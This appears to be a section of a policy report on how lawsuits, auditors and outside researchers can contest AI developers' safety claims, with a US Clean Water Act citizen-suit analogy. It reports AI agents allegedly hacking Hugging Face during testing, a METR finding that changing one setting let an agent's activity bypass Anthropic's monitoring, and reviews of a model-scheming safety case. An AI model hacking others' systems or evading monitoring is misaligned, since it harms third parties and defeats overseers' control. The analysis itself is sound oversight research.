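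According to Bonta's office, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, so an outsider who relied on the company's publications would have missed about two thirds of them. Even the state complains that it has seen too little. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI published a report on the intrusion in August and said that it was isolating its test environments better and adding monitoring.

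### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On 12 November, four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They too rely on the UCL. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post, lists five practices that the groups call unlawful. Two are building AI that improves itself and building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control. The groups also argue that these practices are a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as public safety.

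The nonprofits want a court order that would stop the five developers from building or deploying any system more capable than the most capable ones they had on the day of filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). A second order would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. The groups are therefore not disputing a particular risk determination. If they won, Heron's developer could not release a slightly more capable successor even if every outside expert judged it safer than Heron.

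Much of the factual case consists of the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 remark that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that the future of AI goes very badly at roughly 25 per cent. Two days before the suit, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

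In most challenges, the developer holds the evidence. These quotations get the nonprofits around that problem because executives' statements are public and a court can generally admit a party's own words as evidence against it. They would also embarrass a company that denied the danger in court. But they are mostly forecasts about AI in general. Altman made his remark years before any of the models at issue existed, and Amodei's estimate doesn't show that a given model's safeguards are inadequate. The alleged incidents, including the Hugging Face intrusion, are better evidence of what current systems do, although they support an order for stricter containment more directly than a freeze on development.

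Even if such lawsuits make executives less candid, a company that sells shares to the public must still tell investors about the main risks.

### Whether the nonprofits can show standing

An attorney general can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) without having lost anything. Private parties once could too, and some lawyers used this to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial violations. In 2004, California voters passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have "lost money or property" because of the practice it challenges. The risk of a future catastrophe does not meet that requirement.

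The nonprofits answer that they have already spent money. Irreplaceable says it moved resources from other work to deal with AI risks, EconoTimes reports. This argument depends on *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision. The association, which represents doctors, accused the health insurer Aetna of penalising doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association's staff had spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising doctors on it. The court held that staff time diverted in this way can count as lost money or property. To qualify, the organisation must have been pursuing a genuine existing mission that the practice threatened, and the spending must be separate from the cost of suing or preparing to sue.

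Irreplaceable will therefore have to show what its mission was before it turned to AI risks, what it gave up, and that its staff were doing more than building this case. The defendants will probably also dispute that their conduct caused the spending. The doctors' association was responding to one identifiable Aetna policy. Here, each of the five developers could argue that Irreplaceable would have spent the same money even if that developer had stopped, because the other four would have carried on. The group's best reply is probably to tie particular spending to a particular event, such as money spent writing guidance after the Hugging Face intrusion. That would support standing to challenge careless testing more clearly than standing to challenge all development of stronger models.

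Federal courts have become stricter than California's about diverted resources, so the developers would benefit if they could move the case to federal court.

### The likely defences

If the nonprofits have standing, the developers will probably argue that the nonprofits are asking a judge to make AI policy. California courts can decline to issue a UCL order that would draw them into complex policy better handled by lawmakers or regulators. The requested freeze is open to this objection because a judge would have to define "more capable" and supervise five companies' research. If Heron's successor were better at writing code but worse at biology, for example, the judge would have to decide whether it was more capable overall.

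The developers can also point to SB 53, in which the legislature considered catastrophic risk in 2025 and chose to require frameworks and reports, not to ban development. Under the California Supreme Court's 1999 decision in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular*, a plaintiff cannot use the UCL to attack conduct that another law permits. The nonprofits can reply that the decision protects only conduct that a law actually permits, and that regulating an activity does not mean approving every way of carrying it out. This reply is stronger when applied to systems that break into other people's computers, which is already a crime when people do it, than to research on more capable models.

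The developers could add that a freeze on five companies would leave their competitors, including those in China, free to continue. They also face legal pressure not to slow down. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate suit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI development.

The nonprofits have received little response so far. Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, according to Claims Journal. By 13 November, no defendant had filed a reply and no ruling had been reported.

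### Could a private group enforce SB 53 through the UCL?

The Midas Project did not need standing to make its case in public. SB 53 lets only the attorney general recover its penalties, so a group that wanted to sue over the same breach would need another legal basis. The UCL may provide one, because it treats a breach of almost any other law as an "unlawful" business practice. Plaintiffs can often "borrow" a law in this way even if it gives private parties no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private company sue a supermarket chain under the UCL for selling cigarettes to minors, although the criminal law the company cited did not allow private suits.

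The wording of SB 53 leaves room for borrowing. The word "only" appears in a sentence about civil penalties, which private UCL plaintiffs can't seek. They can ask for a court order or for the return of money that a business wrongly took from them. SB 53 also preserves existing remedies, and it lacks the explicit ban on borrowing found in California's consumer privacy act, which provides that most breaches of it cannot support a private claim under any other law.

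A developer would reply that the legislature deliberately let only one official enforce the law, and that a private suit would defeat that choice. It could cite *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), which involved an insurance statute that private parties cannot enforce. The California Supreme Court ruled that a breach of that statute alone could not support a UCL claim, but it let the policyholder sue because she also alleged false advertising, which is independently unlawful. By analogy, a court might reject a claim that OpenAI broke its framework but allow a claim that it deceived customers about the framework.

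No court appears to have decided whether private parties can use California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) to sue over violations of SB 53. LawAI, a legal research institute, expects the UCL to be used to enforce a different California law, on disclosing training data, "likely at the discretion of the Attorney General". But that law, unlike SB 53, has no enforcement clause that a UCL suit could conflict with. On the text alone, the argument for allowing private suits over SB 53 seems somewhat stronger than the argument against, because the law's enforcement clause restricts who can collect a penalty but not who can ask for a court order.

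Even then, the plaintiff would need to have lost money because of the breach. A business that paid for GPT-5.3-Codex in reliance on OpenAI's safety promises might meet this requirement more easily than a watchdog, but it may have little reason to sue a supplier whose product works.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several of the groups later involved in these disputes. It was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, over its plan to restructure as a more conventional for-profit company, and it used the case to demand documents from nonprofits that had criticised the plan. NBC News counted at least seven in October 2025, including the Midas Project, Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, whose lawyer Tyler Whitmer now represents the plaintiffs in the November suit.

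Calvin said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena during dinner. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, then a bill that Encode supported. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked his group to name the journalists, officials and former employees with whom it had discussed the restructuring. He later said insurers had refused to cover the group because of the dispute. Both men denied that Musk funded their organisations, and they saw the subpoenas as an attempt to intimidate critics.

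Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are an ordinary part of litigation. He argued that Encode had entered the dispute by filing a brief that opposed the restructuring, and that OpenAI had reason to ask who was funding groups that took Musk's side. This explains the questions about donors, but it is a weaker explanation for demanding messages about SB 53, since Musk's case was not about that bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly expressed discomfort with the company's approach.

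Despite the subpoenas, all three groups went on to challenge AI developers or support a challenge in 2026. But this record would not include groups that gave up or never began, and losing insurance could force an organisation with a handful of staff to close. Groups that sue can also expect similar demands for information as a routine part of the case. Since Irreplaceable bases its standing on money it diverted to AI risks, the five developers will be entitled to ask when it spent the money, on what, and whether it was already planning to sue.

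## How can outside researchers check a developer's safety claim?

A developer holds most of the evidence about its model, so an outsider who disputes its conclusion usually has to rely on what the developer publishes or agrees to show.

### Five levels of access

An outside researcher who has only the developer's published reports can show that a released model has no risk report, or that two of the developer's statements conflict. The researcher can also find gaps in the developer's reasoning, but can't see test results that the developer left out.

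With an ordinary user account, a researcher can also test the model itself. A biologist with a Heron account could try to get past the filter that supposedly blocks 96 per cent of dangerous requests. If simply rewording a request works, she has evidence that the safeguard is weak. She learns much less if nothing works, because she may have tried the wrong methods and the filter prevents her from seeing what the model could do without it.

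Some developers give selected evaluators special access, such as a version of the model before release or without its safeguards. With that access, the biologist could repeat the developer's experiment with 200 novices instead of 40. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluation so far has consisted of remote tests like these. Such tests reveal little about how a company uses and supervises its models internally.

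Confidential documents and staff interviews let a reviewer compare what the company knew with what it told the public. Assessors who work inside the company can also test its live systems. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. The employee found that changing a single setting could mislabel an agent's activity and let it bypass the monitoring. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

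Working on site does not guarantee full access, though. After the Hugging Face intrusion, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

| Access | Missing determination | Framework breach | Misleading statement | Wrong conclusion |
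|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Yes, for released models | Only if the documents reveal it | Only if public statements conflict | Can show gaps in the argument |
| Ordinary user account | Adds little | Can show that a promised safeguard is absent | Can disprove claims about the product | Can show that safeguards fail |
| Special model access | Adds little | Adds little | Can test claims about the model's abilities | Can measure abilities directly |
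| Confidential documents and interviews | Yes, including for internal models | Strong evidence | Strong evidence | Can check the data and reasoning |
| Working inside the company | Yes, including for internal models | Can compare promises with daily practice | Strong evidence | Can also test internal safeguards |

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Outside researchers can examine a safety claim in detail using published documents. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed that argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They came from City St George's, University of London; the nonprofit SaferAI; and a taskforce run by Arcadia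 Impact, and had backgrounds in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance. Six reviewers each worked on the project for about a day a week over three months, which adds up to roughly four months of full-time work for one person.

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the reviewers started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers relied on the safety case and other public documents. Each first read the case alone and listed concerns, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. They then worked out for themselves how the model might cause harm, checked every step of DeepMind's argument, and wrote three opposing cases.

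The outside researchers who reviewed Google's safety case lacked much of the information they needed. They could not tell whether Google had used the case to decide on the model's release or had written it as exploratory research. The case did not define "severe harm", so they had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They also could not tell whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools and long-term memory that people might connect to it. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

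The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's central premise that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. DeepMind had concluded from this that a scheming model would need top human-level stealth to do severe harm. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterevidence. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither case was sabotage, and Knight's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. But the CrowdStrike example is hard to dismiss, because a single change did enormous damage without anyone hiding anything.

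Barrett and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not justify the confidence needed to deploy the model. They did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme successfully, which a reviewer with only published documents could hardly have done. They judged the safety case by the standard of a real deployment decision, so the gaps matter less if DeepMind meant the case only as research. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind, and praised the company for publishing the case.

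One recommended approach is for developers to state which decision a safety case supports, define the harm and the system it covers, supply their analysis of what could go wrong, and say which parts of the argument they trust least. Reviewers should form their own view of the risks before reading the developer's analysis.

Closer contact with DeepMind would have saved the reviewers time, because they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material instead of spending part of their four person-months reconstructing it. Even a faster review would be hard to fit into the few weeks between OpenAI's warning about Astra and Astra's release.

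### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), often with access to unpublished material. Its verdicts have varied. In March 2026, its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 "generally clearly represented".

METR (2026) was more critical two months later. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, which METR criticised for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising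 the results. Its argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests. A regulator who asked only whether Opus 4.6 was safe would therefore have found nothing wrong, despite considerable problems with how Anthropic justified its decision. Any law that lets outsiders contest a developer's conclusion would have to choose between reviewing whether the model is safe and reviewing whether the developer justified its decision.

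Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold in the company's policy. The threshold is an early warning for when AI dramatically accelerates the company's progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that this means progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic's public report of August 2026 put the speed-up below a factor of two. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models it covered was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

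METR had read the private version of the report, which was less certain than the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not plainly false. But it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold, which someone with only the public report could not have known. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the confidential evidence, argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

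### Hired auditors and uninvited challengers

Barrett and colleagues could criticise DeepMind's safety case without its permission, but METR needs Anthropic's cooperation for most of its work. A developer that hires an auditor can influence what the auditor examines, sees and publishes. A challenger the developer did not choose can decide what to investigate and publish freely, but usually has far less evidence.

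A developer can keep control over what outside reviewers publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses another part of the August report. The terms of this METR review let Anthropic redact any passage or veto publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR said it expected different terms in future. But if a developer can veto reviews, the published ones may not be typical of those it commissioned.

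Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. But it has twice published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed, which is evidence that it doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. Gyges's point about authority is stronger, because METR cannot make Anthropic run another test or delay a model.

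*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to make hired auditors more independent. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit work and industry. Standard contract terms would stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. Audits would be graded on four levels of assurance. The lowest level matches the best current practice. The highest, which is not yet feasible, would rule out significant deception by the company. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version.

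Charnock and colleagues want assessors to work inside companies continuously, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk staff, and to publish detailed reports at least every three months. An assessor would first report concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as the trust that helps govern Anthropic. If that failed, the assessor could take the most serious ones to a government body, possibly in a largely unredacted report.

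For now, they recommend starting with only the internal steps, because companies might refuse to take part voluntarily if assessors could go to the government. Their example of a suitable senior employee is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who shares the final say on the company's risk determinations. An assessor who disputed a determination would therefore first complain to one of the people who made it. Outside parties would have no formal role at any stage, though the quarterly reports would give them better evidence for their own complaints.

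Hired auditors are about to become more common. In September, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six companies had signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the original pledge as covering "auditors or evaluators", so the company may regard its arrangement with METR as enough.

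In *Fortune*, Schellman CEO Desai (2026) asked who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance services, so it could gain from stricter rules on who may do this work, but her question is fair. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and there too the developer will choose its auditor.

### The exemption in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. But a developer can skip the independent testing if it considers the model "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model.

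The developer must have no reasonable grounds to think that the new model creates materially different risks. The new model must also score no more than negligibly higher than the old one on relevant quick benchmarks. The developer must know of no other difference, such as a change in the model's safeguards, that is likely to increase the risk. These conditions should exclude most big advances in capability, and it makes sense not to repeat a full evaluation for every minor update.

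The developer decides whether the conditions are met, so the exemption depends on another risk determination. Suppose Heron's developer releases a cheaper version with the same benchmark scores, but the filter works less well on it. If the developer hasn't noticed the problem, it may conclude in good faith that the new version is similarly safe, and no outside evaluator will be there to catch it. The AI Office can question the decision, but the Code gives the public no right to demand an evaluation.

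The Code also excuses a developer from outside evaluation if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. In principle, a developer could skip outside evaluation of one model for that reason, then skip it for the model's successor because the two are similar.

### Protection for uninvited testing

Researchers who test a model without an invitation risk having the company suspend their accounts or threaten to sue them. A company's terms of use often forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, but researchers have to make such attempts to check whether the safeguards work.

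A safe harbour would reduce this risk. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith or suspend their accounts for it. Software companies already make similar legal promises to people who look for security flaws, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends them. But a company's promise can't bind prosecutors or other companies. Heron's developer also can't easily tell a biologist who is testing the filter from a criminal who claims to be one. An independent body such as a university could vouch for researchers in advance, but this would exclude people without the right connections.

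Researchers also need somewhere to send their findings. In software, they usually report a flaw privately, give the company time to fix it, and then publish. This would work well for a phrase that gets past Heron's filter, although researchers also need to tell other companies, because the same phrase may work on their models. It is less useful to a critic who thinks the developer set its danger threshold too high, because there is no flaw to repair and no reason to delay publication.

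The EU Code includes a limited safe harbour. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models after release, and not to retaliate against them for testing the models or publishing the results. The evaluators must not misuse user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The company sets the criteria for admission, so a critic it turns away may get neither access nor protection from retaliation.

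### Keeping secrets without hiding the evidence

Developers object that deeper access would expose trade secrets or help attackers. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries handle similar secrets. In US patent cases, for example, experts inspect a rival's source code on secured computers and cannot remove copies. AI assessors could work on company computers in supervised rooms, sign confidentiality agreements, take no copies away, and wait before joining a competitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise it.

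These measures protect information during an assessment, but they do not settle what the public may read afterwards. Charnock and colleagues would let developers redact sensitive details but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and would have assessors say whether the redactions affect their conclusions. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a developer at least disclose that confidential evidence exists and explain its role in the argument.

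Even with such explanations, readers may have to take a great deal on trust. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason when the risk is that AI progress will become too fast, and METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But an outside researcher who doubted METR's conclusion could not have checked it.

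A court could sometimes obtain evidence that outside researchers can't. Charnock and colleagues point out that a federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The possibility of such orders may make developers more reluctant to let assessors write down what they find. Outsiders who sue polluters under the US Clean Water Act can get evidence more easily, because the polluters' own discharge reports are public.

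## How does a US environmental citizen suit work?

A citizen suit is a lawsuit in which a private party enforces a public law. The US Congress first allowed these suits in the Clean Air Act of 1970 and then in the Clean Water Act of 1972. According to Phillis (2026), in *Waiting 26 years ‘for this shoe to drop’*, Congress did so because the federal government had too few resources to pursue every polluter and because some cases were politically awkward for officials, especially when the polluter was part of the government.

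### Suing a polluter, suing an agency and challenging a decision

Section 505 of the Clean Water Act, reproduced in GovInfo's *Citizen suits*, lets "any citizen" sue a company or public body that is "alleged to be in violation" of a pollution limit. The judge decides directly whether the defendant broke the limit. The defendant cannot escape liability by showing that the regulator knew about the breach and took no action.

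The same section lets citizens sue the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to perform a mandatory duty. These cases are often about missed deadlines. For example, EPA must approve or reject a state's list of polluted waters within 30 days. If it misses the deadline and a group sues, the judge can order EPA to decide but won't tell it what to decide. A group also can't normally use such a suit to make EPA prosecute a particular polluter. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs in executions. The Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's refusal to enforce the law.

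Someone who thinks an agency made a bad decision needs a different kind of case from a citizen suit, usually one based on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 or a special review clause. Suppose EPA gives a factory a permit and the neighbours think its zinc limit is too high. They can't sue the factory for staying within the limit, so they have to challenge the permit and show that EPA acted unlawfully or arbitrarily, for instance by ignoring important evidence. If they win, the judge usually sends the decision back to EPA, which may reach the same result with better reasons.

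A suit against a polluter, like a complaint that a developer broke its own framework, therefore leaves open whether the limit is safe.

### From a permit limit to a court order

Suppose a metal-finishing plant called Alder Plating discharges treated wastewater into a river. Its permit limits zinc to 2 milligrams per litre on any day and to an average of 1 milligram per litre over a calendar month. The permit also requires Alder to test its own wastewater and send the results to the state regulator every month. A manager signs each report, and knowingly falsifying one is a crime. The Clean Water Act does not let companies withhold discharge data as a trade secret, so anyone can read the reports.

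A volunteer at a river conservation group compares the reports with the permit. Alder exceeded the daily limit on six days in March. In June it met the daily limit every day, but its average for the month was 1.3 milligrams.

Before suing, the group must notify Alder, the state and EPA of the alleged violations and wait 60 days. Courts enforce this rule strictly. In *Hallstrom v. Tillamook County* (1989), a case under a waste law with the same requirement, two dairy farmers sued the county over the landfill next door and won at trial. The Supreme Court held that the trial court should have dismissed the case because the farmers had notified the county but not the state or EPA.

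The wait gives Alder time to fix its equipment and officials time to bring their own case. In 2025, a group on the Texas coast gave notice that it would sue over plastic pollution, and the state sued first, according to Earthjustice's *Why Trump Is Going After Your Right to Take Polluters to Court*. If EPA or the state is already suing Alder over the same violations and is "diligently prosecuting" the case, the group can't start its own, although it can join a government case in federal court. A warning letter to Alder doesn't block the group's suit, but some administrative fines prevent the group from seeking penalties. One appeals court held that a diligent prosecution need not "be far-reaching or zealous", a ruling cited in the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026).

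A company may prefer to be sued by the regulator. In 1992, Laidlaw, which ran a hazardous-waste incinerator in South Carolina, received a notice from environmental groups and asked the state to sue it. Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. The state and Laidlaw settled for $100,000 on the last day before the notice period ended. A federal judge ruled that this was not diligent prosecution and let the groups' suit continue.

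The group must also claim in good faith that Alder's violations are continuing or likely to recur. *Citizen Suits and Civil Penalties Under the Clean Water Act* describes how appeals courts disagreed about this in the 1980s. The Supreme Court settled the question in *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987). Gwaltney, a Virginia meatpacker, had repeatedly exceeded its permit limits, but its last reported violation came a few weeks before the suit. The Court held that "to be in violation" refers to the present, so citizens cannot sue under section 505 over wholly past violations. Alder could probably avoid the suit if, within the 60 days, it installed equipment that reliably solved the problem. In 1990, Congress changed the Clean Air Act to allow suits over past violations if there is evidence that the polluter repeated them, but it left the Clean Water Act as it was.

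If the case goes ahead, the group mainly has to show that the reported figures exceed the limits. Alder can't defend itself by proving that it tried hard or that the fish survived. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether it could argue that its own measurements were wrong. One rejected that defence in *Sierra Club v. Union Oil* (1987), but another accepted laboratory error as a defence in *United States v. Allegheny Ludlum* (2004).

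A judge who finds for the group can order Alder to comply, for instance by improving its treatment equipment by a set date, and can impose a penalty for each day of each violation, which Alder would pay to the US Treasury. The current maximum is $68,445 a day, which two West Virginia groups are seeking from a graphite manufacturer, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *West Virginia manufacturer challenges private takeover of enforcement* (2026). The judge would probably count the breach of June's average as a violation on all 30 days of that month, as an appeals court did in *Atlantic States Legal Foundation v. Tyson Foods* (1990).

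| Alder's breach | Days of violation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit, March | 6 | $410,670 |
| Monthly average, June | 30 | $2,053,350 |
| Total | 36 | $2,464,020 |

If the judge counted June as a single violation, the maximum would fall to $479,115.

Alder would probably pay much less than the maximum. A judge must consider how serious the violations were, what the company saved by not complying, its record, its efforts to comply and what it can afford. Laidlaw exceeded its mercury limit 489 times. The maximum penalty was then $25,000 per violation, or about $12 million in total. The judge set the penalty at $405,800, less than half of what he found the company had gained by not complying.

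The group that sues can recover only its costs. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 33, §1365*, a court can award reasonable lawyers' and experts' fees to a party that wins or mostly wins. In practice, judges rarely make a losing group pay the company's fees unless the suit was frivolous. If a settlement needs a judge's approval, the Justice Department and EPA first have 45 days to review it.

### How much depends on the number and the report

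The volunteer found Alder's violations using a permit, public reports and some arithmetic. Coplan's *Citizen Litigants Citizen Regulators* lists the ease of proving violations and the monitoring rules in permits among the factors that favour Clean Water Act suits.

If the permit had instead required Alder to take "reasonable steps" to limit zinc, the volunteer could not have told from the reports whether Alder had broken the law. Both sides would have needed experts on what other plating firms do and what better equipment costs. The Supreme Court has also made some of the vaguer permit terms unenforceable. In *City and County of San Francisco v. EPA* (2025), it held that EPA must state what a permit holder has to do, and can't simply make the holder responsible for the quality of the water it discharges into.

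Without Alder's monitoring reports, the group would have had to take its own samples, perhaps from a river that other factories also pollute. In a current air-pollution case, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk and now owned by SpaceX. It alleges that xAI ran 27 gas turbines without an air permit in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a data centre. A plant without a permit doesn't file the reports that a permit would require. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by lawyers for the NAACP, instead shows thermal drone footage of the turbines running. xAI argues that it didn't need a permit because its turbines are "mobile" and therefore exempt.

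Self-reporting can also miss violations, because a company can test carelessly or lie. But Alder's manager signs the report and could be prosecuted for lying in it, so lying is riskier than it would be in a voluntary report.

### What the plaintiff must have at stake

Despite the words "any citizen", a plaintiff must have standing to sue. Craig's *Article III Separation of Powers* traces this requirement to Article III of the US Constitution, which allows federal courts to hear only "cases" or "controversies". To have standing, a plaintiff must have suffered an injury or face an imminent one, the defendant must have caused it, and the court must be able to do something about it. A group can rely on an injury to one of its members, such as someone who has stopped fishing below Alder's outfall.

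The Supreme Court applied this test strictly in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The government had stopped requiring federal agencies to consult wildlife officials about how projects abroad would affect endangered species. Two members of Defenders of Wildlife had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see such animals and hoped to return, but had no definite plans. The Court found that these hopes were not an imminent injury. It also held that Congress can't give everyone standing by allowing "any person" to sue, because an interest in seeing the government obey the law is not a personal injury. After *Lujan*, environmental groups had to find members with a specific connection to the place or animals at issue.

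*Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998) made it harder to sue over late reports. A Chicago manufacturer had failed for years to file reports on its hazardous chemicals, but filed them all after a group gave notice that it would sue. The Court held that the group lacked standing because nothing it asked for would make up for the delay. The group already had the information, and any penalty would go to the Treasury. By the same reasoning, an outsider would struggle to sue in federal court over a late AI risk report if the developer published it during the notice period.

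*Steel Co.* also cast doubt on whether any private plaintiff could seek penalties payable to the Treasury. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the incinerator case, the Court held that such penalties can help plaintiffs by deterring further violations, if the violations were continuing when the suit began. The Court also eased the injury requirement. The trial judge had found no proof that Laidlaw's mercury harmed the environment, but people who lived nearby had stopped swimming and fishing in the river because they feared the pollution. The Court found their concern reasonable and accepted the loss of these activities as an injury. A group suing Alder would therefore not have to prove that the zinc had hurt anyone.

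Groups still have to supply evidence of such an injury. The law firm Fredrikson (2025) reports that in September 2025 a federal court in Minnesota dismissed a Clean Water Act suit against a peat mine because the plaintiff group lacked standing.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) was about credit records, but it affects any law that lets people sue over a broken rule. TransUnion had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It sent the reports of 1,853 of them to other businesses during the period at issue, and the Court allowed only those people to seek damages for the false alerts. The other 6,332 faced a risk that someone would see the error. The Court held that a breach of a statute is not enough to support a lawsuit without concrete harm, even if Congress has created a right to sue. A risk of future harm can still support a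 request for a court order to prevent that harm, but only if the risk is substantial and imminent.

Of these cases, *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) is the closest to a dispute over an AI risk determination. FDA had relaxed its conditions for prescribing mifepristone, an abortion drug, after concluding that it would still be safe. Doctors and medical associations that opposed abortion argued that the evidence did not support this conclusion. They neither prescribed nor took the drug, and FDA's decision did not require them to do anything. They predicted that more women would suffer complications and that some would come to them for emergency treatment, which would take up their time and might force them to act against their consciences. The Supreme Court unanimously found this too speculative and noted that federal law already protects doctors who refuse to perform abortions.

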